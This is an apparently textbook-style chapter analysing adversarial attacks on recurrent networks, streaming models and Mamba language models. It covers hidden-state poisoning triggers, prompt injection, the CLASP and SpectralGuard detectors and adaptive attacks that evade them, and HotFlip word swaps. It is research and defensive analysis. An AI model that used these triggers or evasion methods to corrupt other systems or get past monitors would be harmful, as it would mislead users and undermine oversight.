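A gradient attack on a classifier works backwards from the loss to the input, multiplying derivatives layer by layer. In a recurrent network the hidden state feeds back into itself, so the computation contains a loop, and applying the chain rule backwards never reaches a first layer. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated this loop as the main obstacle to reusing the classifier attacks.

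A recurrent network's loop can be unrolled to compute gradients because any particular input has a finite length. A ten-word sentence, for example, needs ten copies of the update. Engineers began training recurrent networks this way in the late 1980s. An attacker unrolls the network in the same way but takes derivatives with respect to the inputs instead of the weights.

### The recurrent Jacobian

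Take the simple network from earlier, with $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$ and $o_t = V h_t$. Where tanh outputs $h$, its slope is $1-h^2$, so let $D_t$ be the diagonal matrix with the entries $1-h_t^2$, one for each unit. The derivatives for a single step are

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} = D_t U, \qquad \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = D_t W, \qquad \frac{\partial o_t}{\partial h_t} = V.$$

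The input at step $i$ has only one route to the output at step $j$. It enters the state at step $i$, passes through $j-i$ further updates, and leaves through $V$. Multiplying along that route gives

$$\frac{\partial o_j}{\partial x_i} = V\,(D_j W)(D_{j-1} W)\cdots(D_{i+1} W)\,D_i U \qquad (i \le j).$$

For $i > j$ the derivative is zero, because an output cannot depend on an input that has not yet arrived. The derivatives for all $i$ and $j$ form the recurrent Jacobian, which shows how strongly and in which direction each input step changes each output step.

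An attacker who only needs the gradient of a loss $L$ does not have to build the whole table. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of $L$ with respect to $h_t$. Starting from the last step, where the second term below is absent, one works backwards:

$$g_t = V^{T}\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t} + W^{T} D_{t+1}\, g_{t+1}, \qquad \nabla_{x_t} L = U^{T} D_t\, g_t.$$

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every input step. If the inputs are continuous numbers, such as audio samples or sensor readings, the fast gradient sign method and PGD work as they do on images.

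### How memory amplifies or forgets a perturbation

The repeated factor $D_t W$ is what sets recurrent networks apart, and a one-number network without the tanh shows its effect. Let $h_t = w h_{t-1} + x_t$ with $h_0 = 0$, run it for ten steps, and take $h_{10}$ as the output. Unrolling gives

$$h_{10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w^{10-i} x_i,$$

so the input at step $i$ has weight $w^{10-i}$. If the attacker may change every input by up to $\epsilon$, the largest possible shift in the output is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

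| $w$ | Weight of first input, 10 steps | Largest shift, 10 steps | Weight of first input, 100 steps | Largest shift, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 6.5$\epsilon$ | 0.00003 | 10$\epsilon$ |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10$\epsilon$ | 1 | 100$\epsilon$ |
| 1.1 | 2.36 | 15.9$\epsilon$ | 12,500 | 138,000$\epsilon$ |

With $w = 0.9$, the effect of each input change shrinks at every later step. The total shift therefore never exceeds $10\epsilon$, however long the sequence, and nearly all of it comes from the last few dozen inputs. With $w = 1.1$, the oldest change has the largest effect because every later step enlarges it.

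*RNN-Guard* (2023) distinguishes one-frame attacks, which alter a single step, from multi-frame attacks, which may alter several or all steps. On the toy network, a one-frame attack is strongest on the last input when $w = 0.9$, giving a shift of $\epsilon$, and on the first input when $w = 1.1$, giving a shift of $2.36\epsilon$. Most practical attacks alter several frames, since altering one is often not enough.

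The same pattern holds for networks with non-linear updates. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, bound the distance between the clean and perturbed hidden states. Their bound grows linearly with the network's sensitivity to its input and exponentially with its sensitivity to its previous state. In the toy network, doubling the weight on the input likewise doubles the shift, while raising $w$ from 0.9 to 1.1 increases it nearly 14,000-fold over a hundred steps.

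In an LSTM, the forget gate $f_t$ takes the place of $w$ on the path through the memory $c_t$, so a perturbation persists while the gate stays near 1. In a separate attack, an attacker can use the gates to overwrite the hidden state.

### Why a vanished gradient can look like robustness

Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, encountered the forgetting case in practice. They attacked WaveRNN, which classifies a speaker's sex, emotion or identity from raw audio. Each clip is six seconds long, or 96,000 samples, and an LSTM combines information from successive 40-millisecond frames. The gradient of the loss with respect to the audio was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples, so a fast gradient sign attack would have made useful changes only to the end of the clip.

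They call this an inherent problem of recurrent networks, but their proof does not establish this. It bounds each factor in the chain by the slope of tanh, which is at most 1, and leaves out the weight matrix $W$. Gradients often vanish in trained networks on long inputs, but with large enough weights the product can grow, as it does in the toy network with $w = 1.1$.

A tiny gradient can mean that the early input has almost no influence, as in the toy network with $w = 0.9$. It can also mean that the network is flat only near the clean input. A tanh unit whose total input is 5 outputs 0.9999 and has a slope of about 0.0002, so a gradient attack gets almost no signal from it. If many small changes together lower that total by 6, the output falls to −0.76. This second case is gradient masking, even though no defence is involved.

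Gong and Poellabauer avoided the problem by transferring attacks from a substitute network. They trained the substitute, WaveCNN, which processes each frame the same way as the original network but replaces the LSTM with convolutional layers, so useful gradients reach the whole clip. They attacked WaveCNN with two rounds of the fast gradient sign method and tested the results on both networks.

| Task | Budget (audio scaled 0 to 1) | WaveRNN error, clean → attacked | WaveCNN error, clean → attacked |
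|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (2 classes) | 0.015 | 16% → 48% | 15% → 42.5% |
| Sex (2 classes) | 0.02 | 12% → 31% | 12% → 25% |
| Speaker (4 classes) | 0.032 | 31% → 62% | 29% → 44% |

The recurrent network did worse than the substitute on all three tasks, even though the attacker had never used the recurrent network's gradients. The emotion recogniser was barely better than chance, which gives 50% error with two classes. Ten listeners still identified the emotion correctly every time in altered clips with a budget of 0.02, and judged all the clips natural. Testing WaveRNN only with its own gradients might have made it look like the safer model.

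*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists another warning sign, a success rate that does not rise with more iterations. The fix depends on where the gradient disappears. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in feedforward networks that read ballot marks to extreme confidence and the limits of floating-point arithmetic, and uses a modified loss to make the attack work again. A new loss does not help much when the gradient fades between time steps, because it changes only the start of the backward pass.

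### Changing the words of a film review

Papernot and colleagues tested their method on an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its vocabulary has 10,000 words plus one symbol for all others, and it represents each word by an embedding of 128 numbers. The gradient gives the direction in which to move an embedding, but most points in the embedding space do not correspond to any word.

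Their algorithm settles for the word whose embedding lies most nearly in the right direction. While the review keeps its original class $y$, the attacker picks a word position $i$ and replaces the word there with

$$\arg\min_{z \in \text{vocabulary}} \big\|\,\mathrm{sign}(x_i - z) - \mathrm{sign}(J[i,y])\,\big\|,$$

where $x_i$ is the current embedding and $J[i,y]$ is the derivative of the score for class $y$ with respect to it. If $x_i - z$ has the same signs as the derivative, then moving from $x_i$ to $z$ should lower the score. The rule compares only signs, so it ignores both the distance of the move and how much each coordinate matters.

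The attack changed the classification of all 2,000 training reviews. It replaced an average of 9.18 words per review, or about one word in eight, as the reviews averaged 71.06 words. This result is less impressive because Papernot and colleagues report the attack only on the training reviews, which the network had learned perfectly. The network classified only 78.21% of unseen reviews correctly.

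The algorithm also does nothing to preserve grammar or meaning, so its output is often not English. One negative review became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", where "Excellent" replaced "I". A person can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but would notice at once that something is wrong with the sentence. Papernot and colleagues left this problem to future work. Later token-search methods for text models choose their replacements more carefully.

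Long-range forgetting was probably less of a hindrance here than in WaveRNN because the next layer averages the LSTM's outputs over all the words, which gives every word a short path to the final output. In the toy network with $w = 0.9$, averaging all ten states gives the first input a weight of 0.65 and the last a weight of only 0.1. When the network reads out only the final state, the last input has more weight than the first. The vulnerability of an early input therefore depends on the output layer as well as on the recurrence.

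### Steering one step of an output sequence

The second experiment of Papernot and colleagues concerned a network that returns a sequence. They replaced the usual condition of a wrong label with closeness to a chosen output $y^*$:

$$\min \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|f(x+\delta) - y^*\| < \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the error the attacker will tolerate. To change output step $j$, they look for input steps with large Jacobian entries for $j$ and small ones for the other output steps.

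They trained a small network on 100 artificial pairs of sequences, each ten steps long, with five numbers per input step and three per output step. Each output was built to depend strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. In their example, they changed a chosen number at output step 5 and another at step 8 by making large changes to one number at input step 4 and one at step 6. These lags match the ones built into the data, so the Jacobian led them to the right inputs. The evidence is one plotted example, with no success rate or measure of perturbation size.

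Changing one output step without changing the others is harder when the network has a long memory. In the toy network, adding $\delta$ to the input at step $j$ also shifts every later state. An attacker can return the state to its clean value by adding $-w\delta$ at step $j+1$, but this correction must also fit within the perturbation budget.

### Attacking a stream as it arrives

All these attacks need the whole sequence before they begin. A patient monitor or a self-driving car receives its input live, so an attacker at step $t$ knows only the inputs so far. The attacker also cannot change a perturbation that the network has already processed.

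This would hardly matter for the linear toy network, because the weights $w^{10-i}$ do not depend on the inputs, so an attacker who knows $w$ can plan every change in advance. In a real network, the later effect of a change made now depends on the factors $D_{t+1}, D_{t+2}, \dots$, which in turn depend on inputs that have not yet arrived.

In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) describe the resulting tradeoff, in which an attacker who waits longer sees more of the input but can alter less of it. They first ran a slow, gradient-free search on more than 20,000 complete voice commands to find the best times to play five 0.01-second noise bursts in each. They then trained a recurrent network to predict those times from the part of the command it had heard so far.

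Gong and colleagues' live attacker changed the recognised word in up to 43.5% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the expert. Both figures come from the loudest noise tested, which listeners would hear, although they say it sounds like ordinary loudspeaker buzz. The victim was a convolutional network that gave one answer per command, so this test does not show how to attack a recurrent network that answers at every step.

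Deka and colleagues borrowed their approach from control theory, which studies how to steer a system over time. They treat the hidden state as the system and the perturbation as the steering. The attacker picks a function $V(h)$ that is large when the state is heading for a wrong answer, and at every step makes the change that raises $V$ fastest:

$$\delta_t = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{T} \nabla_h V\right).$$

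This needs only the current input and state, and the amount of computation per step is constant. In effect, $\nabla_h V$ replaces the long product of future factors that the attacker cannot compute.

They tested it on a recurrent network that reads handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. Accuracy fell from 96% to 61% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.05, to 30% at 0.1 and to 13% at 0.2. On a network that recognises activities from motion sensors, the attack changed the answer for 85% to 100% of signals in five of the six activities, but for only 21% when the person was lying down. On film reviews, they used the language model GPT-2 to propose replacements that fit the preceding words, but the attack still produced ungrammatical text, such as describing a bad film as "so forgive".

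Deka and colleagues also prove that some perturbation drives the two states steadily apart if the network's own dynamics are expanding, which in the toy network means $w > 1$. A tanh network, however, cannot meet the condition they derive. A unit's weight on its own past, $u$, would have to exceed $\cosh^2 a$ for every total input $a$ that the state can produce. Some of those inputs are at least as large as $u$ in absolute value, and $\cosh^2 u$ is always greater than $u$. This makes sense, because states confined between −1 and 1 cannot move apart everywhere. The theorem may still describe stretches of a sequence, but the evidence for the attack comes from the experiments.

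### Guessing the future inputs

A greedy attack can be much weaker than one that plans ahead. Suppose $w = -0.9$ in the toy network, so that each step reverses the sign of the memory. A greedy attacker who pushes the current state up at every step shifts the final output by only $0.34\epsilon$, because successive pushes nearly cancel. If the attacker plans ahead and alternates the direction of the pushes, the shift is $6.5\epsilon$.

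Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, therefore have the attacker plan with imagined inputs. At step $t$ the ideal perturbation minimises the losses from now on,

$$\delta_t = \arg\min_{\|\delta_t\|_p \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{i=t}^{L} \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{adv}}(x_i, y^a_i, \delta_i, h^{\delta}_i),$$

where $y^a_i$ is the output the attacker wants at step $i$ and $h^{\delta}_i$ is the hidden state after all the perturbations so far. Their Predictive Attack proceeds in four moves:

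1. A second recurrent network, trained on example streams, predicts the next $K$ inputs.
2. PGD optimises the current perturbation and the $K$ future ones together on the imagined sequence.
3. The attacker applies only the current perturbation and discards the rest.
4. When the next real input arrives, the process starts again.

Joe and colleagues compared the Predictive Attack with a greedy attacker, who considers only the current loss, and a clairvoyant one, who sees the entire stream. The victim models classified images column by column, predicted hospital deaths, identified people from how they walk, forecast energy use and steered a car. On the classification tasks, the Predictive Attack's success rate averaged 98% of the clairvoyant attacker's and 138% of the greedy attacker's.

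Those averages come from the largest budget for each task, which was 0.6 on inputs that range from 0 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom has less need to plan ahead. The advantage over the greedy attack remains at smaller budgets, but its size varies. On hospital data with a budget of 0.15, the victim gave the attacker's chosen answer at 85% of time steps, against 52% for the greedy attack. On walking data with a budget of 0.3, the figures were 34% and 28%.

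The attack does not need accurate predictions. When Joe and colleagues replaced them with inputs drawn at random from past data, the attack kept 93% of its performance on average. Most of the gain seems to come from accounting for how the hidden state carries a change forward, and only a little from knowing which inputs come next. Mixing 40% noise into the predictions also reduced performance only slightly on most tasks. They conclude that the attack still beats the greedy one, but on the walking data it fell to 25%, below the greedy attack's 28%.

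The attack's speed limits where it is practical. It needs about 0.03 seconds per step on hospital records, which arrive hourly. For the car it needs 0.25 seconds per step, but a new camera frame arrives every 0.03 seconds, so the attacker would fall behind almost immediately. The attack is also less effective when the attacker doesn't have the victim's weights. In classification, perturbations built on a copy with the same architecture but different weights kept an average of 63% of their success.

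The attacker can also choose when the error appears, because the loss can vary over time. Joe and colleagues confined errors to the last quarter of a sequence by penalising earlier ones. They also made a steering error appear suddenly, which gives a driver less time to react than a gradual drift.

### Newer attacks on streams

Real attackers may want to act rarely, to avoid detection. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, treat choosing when to attack as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must hire or reject each on the spot. Their attacker, who may attack $k$ items in a stream, first watches without acting, remembers the $k$ most promising items, and then attacks later items that beat the weakest of them. For $k = 2$ this secures at least 42.7% of the value available with hindsight, in the limit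 of a long stream. The models they attack classify separate images and have no memory, so the method doesn't account for how an early attack changes later ones.

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attack electricity forecasts using a limited buffer of recent data and strike at fewer than 10% of time steps. They report errors up to 2.42 times those of an attack that does not select its time steps. They say they strike when the forecaster is confident, but their rule triggers when its prediction interval is unusually wide, which normally signals uncertainty. The comparison is biased towards their method because they measure error against true demand on the attacked steps alone. Forecasts are probably worse at those steps even without an attack, so part of the 2.42 may come from picking hard steps. Their forecaster is convolutional and uses no data from before its input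 window.

Such sliding windows also create a consistency problem, because a single sensor reading appears in many successive windows but an attacker can alter it only once. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), existing attacks on forecasters build a separate perturbation for each window, an approach carried over from attacks on images. These perturbations can give the same reading different values in different windows, which an attacker could not inject into a live stream.

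*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) demonstrates a consistent alternative on one real recording from particle-accelerator equipment. A single perturbation, optimised over a run of neighbouring windows, changed the classifier's prediction throughout the targeted stretch without affecting the rest of the recording.

*VSMask* (2023) also uses prediction, but to protect live speech, forecasting the noise to add to a speaker's next words so that a voice-cloning system cannot copy the voice. The noise has to be ready before the words are spoken, the same constraint an attacker faces on a stream.

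## Overwriting the memory of a recurrent language model

When a recurrent network forgets quickly, early perturbations fade along with everything else it read early on. An attacker who can cause this forgetting can make the network forget important text by adding a few words after it, without changing the text itself. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) call this hidden-state poisoning in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*.

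The attacker could be anyone who contributes text to a document that the model will read. The attacker inserts a short string, called a trigger, and leaves the rest of the document unchanged, so the usual perturbation budget does not apply. If the attack works, the model can no longer answer questions about what came before the trigger.

### How a token shrinks the stored state

Mamba's version of the state update is

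$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad \bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}\big(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t)\big).$$

The network computes the step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token, and the function $\mathrm{softplus}(u)=\ln(1+e^u)$ keeps it positive. The matrix $A$ is diagonal with negative entries, so each number in the state has its own factor between 0 and 1. For an entry of −1, a step size of 0.01 gives a factor of 0.99, and a step size of 0.69 gives 0.5.

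The step size also controls how much of the new token enters the state, because the input's weight for the same entry is proportional to one minus the factor. A token with a large step size therefore both erases old content and writes new content, much as an LSTM does when its forget gate is near 0 and its input gate is near 1.

The factors multiply from token to token. Six tokens in a row with a factor of 0.5 leave $0.5^6 = 1/64$, or 1.6%, of the old value, while six tokens with a factor of 0.99 leave 94%. Later tokens can't restore the lost part because that layer has no other copy.

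Le Mercier and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose each token of the trigger multiplies the size of the old state by at most $\rho<1$. After $L$ tokens at most $\rho^L\|h\|$ remains, and if the last token writes something of size $m$, the new material outweighs the old once

$$L > \frac{\log(\|h\|/m)}{-\log\rho}.$$

If the old state is ten times as large as $m$, four tokens are enough at $\rho=0.5$ and 22 at $\rho=0.9$.

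A Transformer stores a separate set of vectors for every earlier token and takes a weighted average of them whenever it processes a new one. A trigger adds its own vectors and may attract some of the weight, but it doesn't change the vectors of the earlier text, so the model can still use them when a question arrives. In *SpectralGuard*, Bonetto (2026) expects Mamba to be more vulnerable than a Transformer, mainly because a Mamba layer has to fit the whole history into a state of fixed size.

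The bound shows that overwriting is possible, but it is less informative about real triggers than it seems, because every token has factors below 1 and so ordinary text also satisfies the condition. The attack needs a short string whose factors are far lower than usual for nearly all the stored numbers at once. The bound also describes only a single layer, while Mamba-2.8b, the main model in the experiments, has 64 blocks, each with its own state and a side path that carries the current token around it.

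Le Mercier and colleagues checked this effect directly in the first block by comparing the state after an abstract followed by a string with the state after the string alone. With the best six-token string, the two states had a cosine similarity of 0.997, so the direction of the state kept hardly any trace of the abstract. Overwriting the first block is evidently not enough to make the model fail, though, because most of the strings they later optimised against that block harmed the model's answers less than strings they had written by hand.

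### The retrieval test

To measure the damage, Le Mercier and colleagues built the RoBench-25 benchmark from 120 abstracts of papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The papers are too recent for the models to have seen in training. For each abstract, GPT-5 wrote one question with the answer "true" and one with the answer "false", and a person and a second model checked them. Each prompt contains, in order, the target abstract, the trigger, up to six unrelated abstracts of about 260 tokens each, and the questions.

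Since guessing gets half the answers right, the benchmark reports a skill score:

$$S = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.5}{1 - 0.5}\right).$$

A score of 1 means that every answer is right, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing, or does worse.

The main comparison is between Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of the same size trained on the same data. Neither model had instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Le Mercier and colleagues wrote seven triggers by hand, without access to the model's weights, and tested each in four versions of the prompt. The versions had no protective instruction, one of two such instructions, or both. One instruction warns the model at the start to disregard any request to forget, and the other reminds it before the questions to use the target abstract.

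Without protective instructions, Mamba's score fell by 62% on average, from 0.242 to about 0.09. SmolLM3-3B, an instruction-tuned Transformer of similar size, stayed near 0.998 throughout.

### What the 62% fall amounts to

A skill score of 0.242 corresponds to about 149 correct answers out of 240, and 0.09 to about 131, so Mamba gave about 18 fewer correct answers with the triggers, on a test where guessing would get 120 right. Without a trigger, it answered only 61.5% of questions correctly across all four versions of the prompt. Five of the seven triggers had a statistically significant effect, each lowering accuracy by 5 to 8 points, while the other two lowered it by about 2 points each. The effect is real, but the percentage drop in skill looks large mainly because Mamba's skill was so low without the triggers.

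Pythia's clean score of 0.033 is close to guessing, so no trigger could have hurt it much, and several raised its score slightly. Pythia and Mamba are well matched in size and training data, but comparing them is nearly useless as a test of architecture because Pythia, the Transformer, can't do the task. SmolLM3-3B can do the task, but it differs from Mamba in training as well as architecture. The right comparison would be an instruction-tuned SSM of similar skill, but none was available.

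The first version of the paper mistakenly reported that one trigger drove Mamba's score to zero in every version of the prompt. The revised paper traces this to scoring code that cut the first letter off each answer, so that "True" became "rue" and was marked wrong. With correct scoring, Mamba gets 59.7% of answers right with that trigger and 61.5% without it. The same error affected an automated search for stronger triggers, in which 38 of the 146 strings tried on Mamba scored near zero for that reason alone. A search that optimises a benchmark score can exploit errors in the scoring instead of finding stronger triggers.

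Among the remaining 108 strings, the most effective lowered Mamba's accuracy from 59.2% to 51.7%. A harmless control with the same format but the opposite meaning, stating that the model had kept the earlier text, lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. Most of the damage therefore comes from the string's format, and little from any instruction to forget.

That is compatible with overwriting, which doesn't depend on meaning. It is also compatible with distraction, in which a model trained only to continue text takes the string as a sign that the subject has changed. Under the five effective triggers, Mamba's average score was 0.05 without the reminder before the questions and 0.13 with it. If the trigger had wiped out the abstract completely, the reminder should have had nothing to recover, so the difference hints that some of the abstract survived. The gain is small, though, and the reminder repeats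 the abstract's title, which may help by itself.

### Mamba-2 and hybrid models

In Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, the stored numbers are divided into groups called heads, and a token shrinks all the numbers in a head by the same factor. However, an attacker has to find tokens that shrink many heads at the same time. Hybrid models interleave Mamba or Mamba-2 layers with the attention layers of a Transformer, which could recover what the other layers lose. Le Mercier and colleagues tested one hybrid of each kind. Jamba-1.7-Mini has 52 billion parameters, and seven out of eight of its layers are Mamba layers. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters, 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers.

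| Model | Kind | Skill score, no trigger | Skill score, seven hand-written triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | SSM | 0.242 | about 0.09 on average |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | SSM | 0.117 | 0.058 to 0.267 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer, instruction-tuned | near 0.998 | near 0.998 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | hybrid, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |
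| Nemotron-3-Nano | hybrid, instruction-tuned | 0.892 | 0.683 to 1.000 |

Mamba-2's figures come from prompts with the reminder, which raised Mamba's clean score to 0.275. Three of the seven triggers lowered Mamba-2's score and three raised it, one to more than double the clean value. An automated search then tried 95 strings and found 37 that brought the score to zero, which Le Mercier and colleagues call total collapse. However, Mamba-2's accuracy was only 56% before the attack, and it fell to about 46% under the most effective strings. The search chose its strings by their results on this benchmark, so luck may account for part of the drop.

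The hand-written triggers had no effect on Jamba. Its attention layers, size or instruction tuning may have protected it, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Only one trigger hurt Nemotron, lowering its score from 0.892 to 0.683. The same trigger caused the scoring error, and it had no significant effect on Mamba once the scores were corrected. If Nemotron and Mamba shared a weakness in their recurrent layers, one would expect the same strings to hurt both.

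Le Mercier and colleagues also report that an optimised trigger containing a special control marker reduced the scores of Mamba, Pythia and Jamba to zero, while the instruction-tuned Transformers resisted it. Since Pythia is a Transformer, they suspect the failure is not specific to recurrence. A simpler possible explanation is the faulty scoring code, which deleted such markers from the transcript but counted them when locating the start of the answer, so it could have cut off the beginning of the answers. The revised paper identifies Mamba's zero for the marker alone as an artefact of this kind. Jamba's zero score needs retesting before anyone relies on it.

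In a separate benchmark, such strings made Jamba more likely to follow instructions planted in its input, an attack known as prompt injection.

### Activation size in the middle blocks

If triggers disturb Mamba's internal computation, a defender might detect them there. Le Mercier and colleagues measured the length ($\ell_2$ norm) of each block's output vector at the token just after the trigger, and compared it with the skill score for each of the seven triggers and the clean prompt. In blocks 28 to 37 of Mamba-2.8b, longer vectors went with lower scores, with correlations from −0.91 to −0.97 and the strongest at block 29. Other research had located factual recall in Mamba's middle layers, so they proposed that the trigger first saturates the state in the early blocks and the middle blocks then amplify the disturbance.

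Eight data points are few for such a claim, and one of them is the trigger with the false zero. That trigger produced the longest vector at block 29, 12.06 compared with 9.49 for the clean prompt, so it pulled the correlation strongly towards −1. An appendix to the revised paper still lists the old correlations. Using Mamba's average scores from the four versions of the prompt, the block-29 correlation is −0.86 if the trigger scores zero, about −0.2 with its corrected score, and about −0.76 if the trigger is left out. Triggers do lengthen the vectors in these blocks, but the length predicts the damage much less well than the published figure suggests.

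### Detectors that read internal signals

Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), in *CLASP*, built a detector on this idea. It runs a document through Mamba-2.8b before any other model processes it, and represents each token with 409 numbers taken from the block outputs. Of these, 45 are individual activations that fire more often on triggers, and the rest are summary statistics such as the mean and the norm. A classifier made of many small decision trees then labels each token as malicious or harmless.

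They tested CLASP on 2,483 résumés, since job applicants have a motive to tamper with screening models. Each résumé appeared in three versions: one clean, one with one or two of 15 triggers inserted, and one with harmless strings of similar format in the same places. With the best 200 of the 409 features, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are malicious with the share of malicious items that the detector flags, was 99.3% for whole documents and 95.9% for single tokens.

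The tests on unfamiliar triggers matter more. When Le Mercier and colleagues left one trigger out of training at a time, the document score averaged 96.9%, but the test sets still contained the other 14 triggers, which the detector had seen. In a harder test, they held out a whole family of five triggers at a time. The average fell to 91.6%, and the score for the family that mixes control markers with claims of deleted content fell to 82.2%. Even these figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the detection threshold that gave the best score on the test data, which a defender facing a new attack would not have.

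Some of the labels are also doubtful. Two of the 15 "harmful" triggers are the ones that had no significant effect on Mamba in the revised attack paper, and one of the "harmless" strings is the control that lowered Mamba's score by 5.4 points. A detector that separates these two lists so well is probably recognising wording and format at least as much as damage to the memory, although its features were presented as a signature of hidden-state corruption.

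Le Mercier and colleagues note that CLASP has not been tested against an adaptive attack, and that an attacker who knew its features might find strings that corrupt the state without producing the usual pattern. They also advise against letting the detector reject documents by itself, since it tends to raise false alarms on semicolons, dashes and the word "I", which are common in legitimate résumés.

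SpectralGuard monitors the transition factors. For each token and layer, Bonetto computes the spectral radius of $\bar{A}_t$, which for Mamba's diagonal matrix is the largest factor. A low radius means that even the longest-lasting part of the state fades quickly. Bonetto also built a gradient-based attack that lowers the radius. Bonetto reports that on Mamba-130M, a small model of the same family, the attack cut the radius from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy on a recall task from 72% to 20%.

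These results are hard to accept. Without an attack, the same model reportedly solves 61% of school maths problems and 48% of programming tasks in the test sets. Mamba-2.8b, which is more than twenty times larger, barely beats guessing on true-or-false questions about an abstract it has just read. In another experiment, Bonetto capped the radius at 0.99 in a single layer, and accuracy fell from 100% to 2%. Such a cap should change little in a model whose radius averages 0.98, so the intervention probably broke something else.

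The detector's main reported F1 score, 0.961, comes from a version that combines measurements from all 24 layers of Mamba-130M. The test used 250 ordinary texts from Wikipedia and 250 adversarial prompts made by shuffling words. In the single-layer measurements, the average radius was 0.9086 for the ordinary texts and 0.9090 for the shuffled ones, so it did not collapse. The detector may simply have learned to recognise scrambled text.

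Unlike CLASP's inventors, Bonetto ran adaptive attacks. An attacker who kept the radius near its normal value cut the F1 score of a single-layer version from 0.619 to 0.370. The 24-layer version scored 0.950 against that attacker and 0.842 against one who imitated normal statistics across several layers. Against the second attacker, it missed a fifth of the attacks and raised a false alarm on a tenth of ordinary prompts. Bonetto designed both the attacks and the defence, so an outsider might find stronger attacks, as Tramèr and colleagues did against other defences.

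The radius is only the largest of the factors that multiply a layer's stored numbers. An attacker who halved all but one of those numbers at every token would therefore erase nearly all of the layer's memory without changing the radius. Bonetto argues that an attacker who evades the detector by keeping the radius high must leave the memory intact, but concedes that this argument rests on an unproven assumption and that an attack on selected parts of the state would evade the current detector.

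## Changing words to control a text model's output

The triggers in the Mamba experiments were strings added to the text, which a reader would notice at once. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to edit the existing text instead.

### Why a small step goes nowhere

Suppose a film-review classifier has a vocabulary of three words and represents each by two numbers: "good" is (1, 0), "fine" is (0.8, 0.3) and "dull" is (−1, 0.2). A positive review contains "good", and the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's vector is (−2, 1).

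A fast gradient sign step of 0.1 moves the embedding of "good" from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1). No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "good", so rounding to a real word undoes the attack.

Attackers therefore limit themselves to changing at most $r$ characters or words, however large each change is. But even one edit can change the meaning. As Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, inserting "not" can reverse a whole sentence. A photograph altered by at most 8/255 per colour value still shows the same thing, whereas a text attack that stays within its edit limit also has to preserve the meaning, and there is no agreed way to measure whether it does.

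### Ranking swaps with a single gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to compare real words instead of moving towards points between them. If $e_i$ is the embedding at position $i$ and $e_v$ is the embedding of a candidate $v$, the swap changes the loss by approximately

$$(e_v - e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i} L.$$

In the toy classifier, replacing "good" with "fine" gives (−0.2, 0.3)·(−2, 1) = 0.7, and replacing it with "dull" gives (−2, 0.2)·(−2, 1) = 4.2. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every candidate at every position. Testing each swap separately would take 300,000 runs of the model for a 30-word text and a vocabulary of 10,000. The 2016 attack on film reviews compared only the signs of the two vectors, while HotFlip also uses their sizes.

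The formula is a first-order estimate, which is accurate for small changes, but swapping a word is a large change. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after every edit and uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising sequences of edits at each step.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a news classifier that reads text character by character. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's label for one story from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", at 95%. Changing at most 10% of the characters fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. People labelled the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals (85.7% against 87.5%).

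Swapping whole words was much harder. In the toy example, choosing the swap by gradient gives "dull", but a review that calls the film dull is no longer positive, so the classifier should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also left function words such as "the" unchanged. These rules would reject "dull" (similarity −0.98) and accept "fine" (0.94). Under them, one or two swaps fooled a real sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one scathing review, changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label it positive.

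### Mixing words to make the choice continuous

Guo and colleagues postpone the choice of words until the end. Each position gets a list of probabilities $\pi_i$ over the whole vocabulary, and the model receives the matching mixture of embeddings:

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{v} \pi_{i,v}\, e_v.$$

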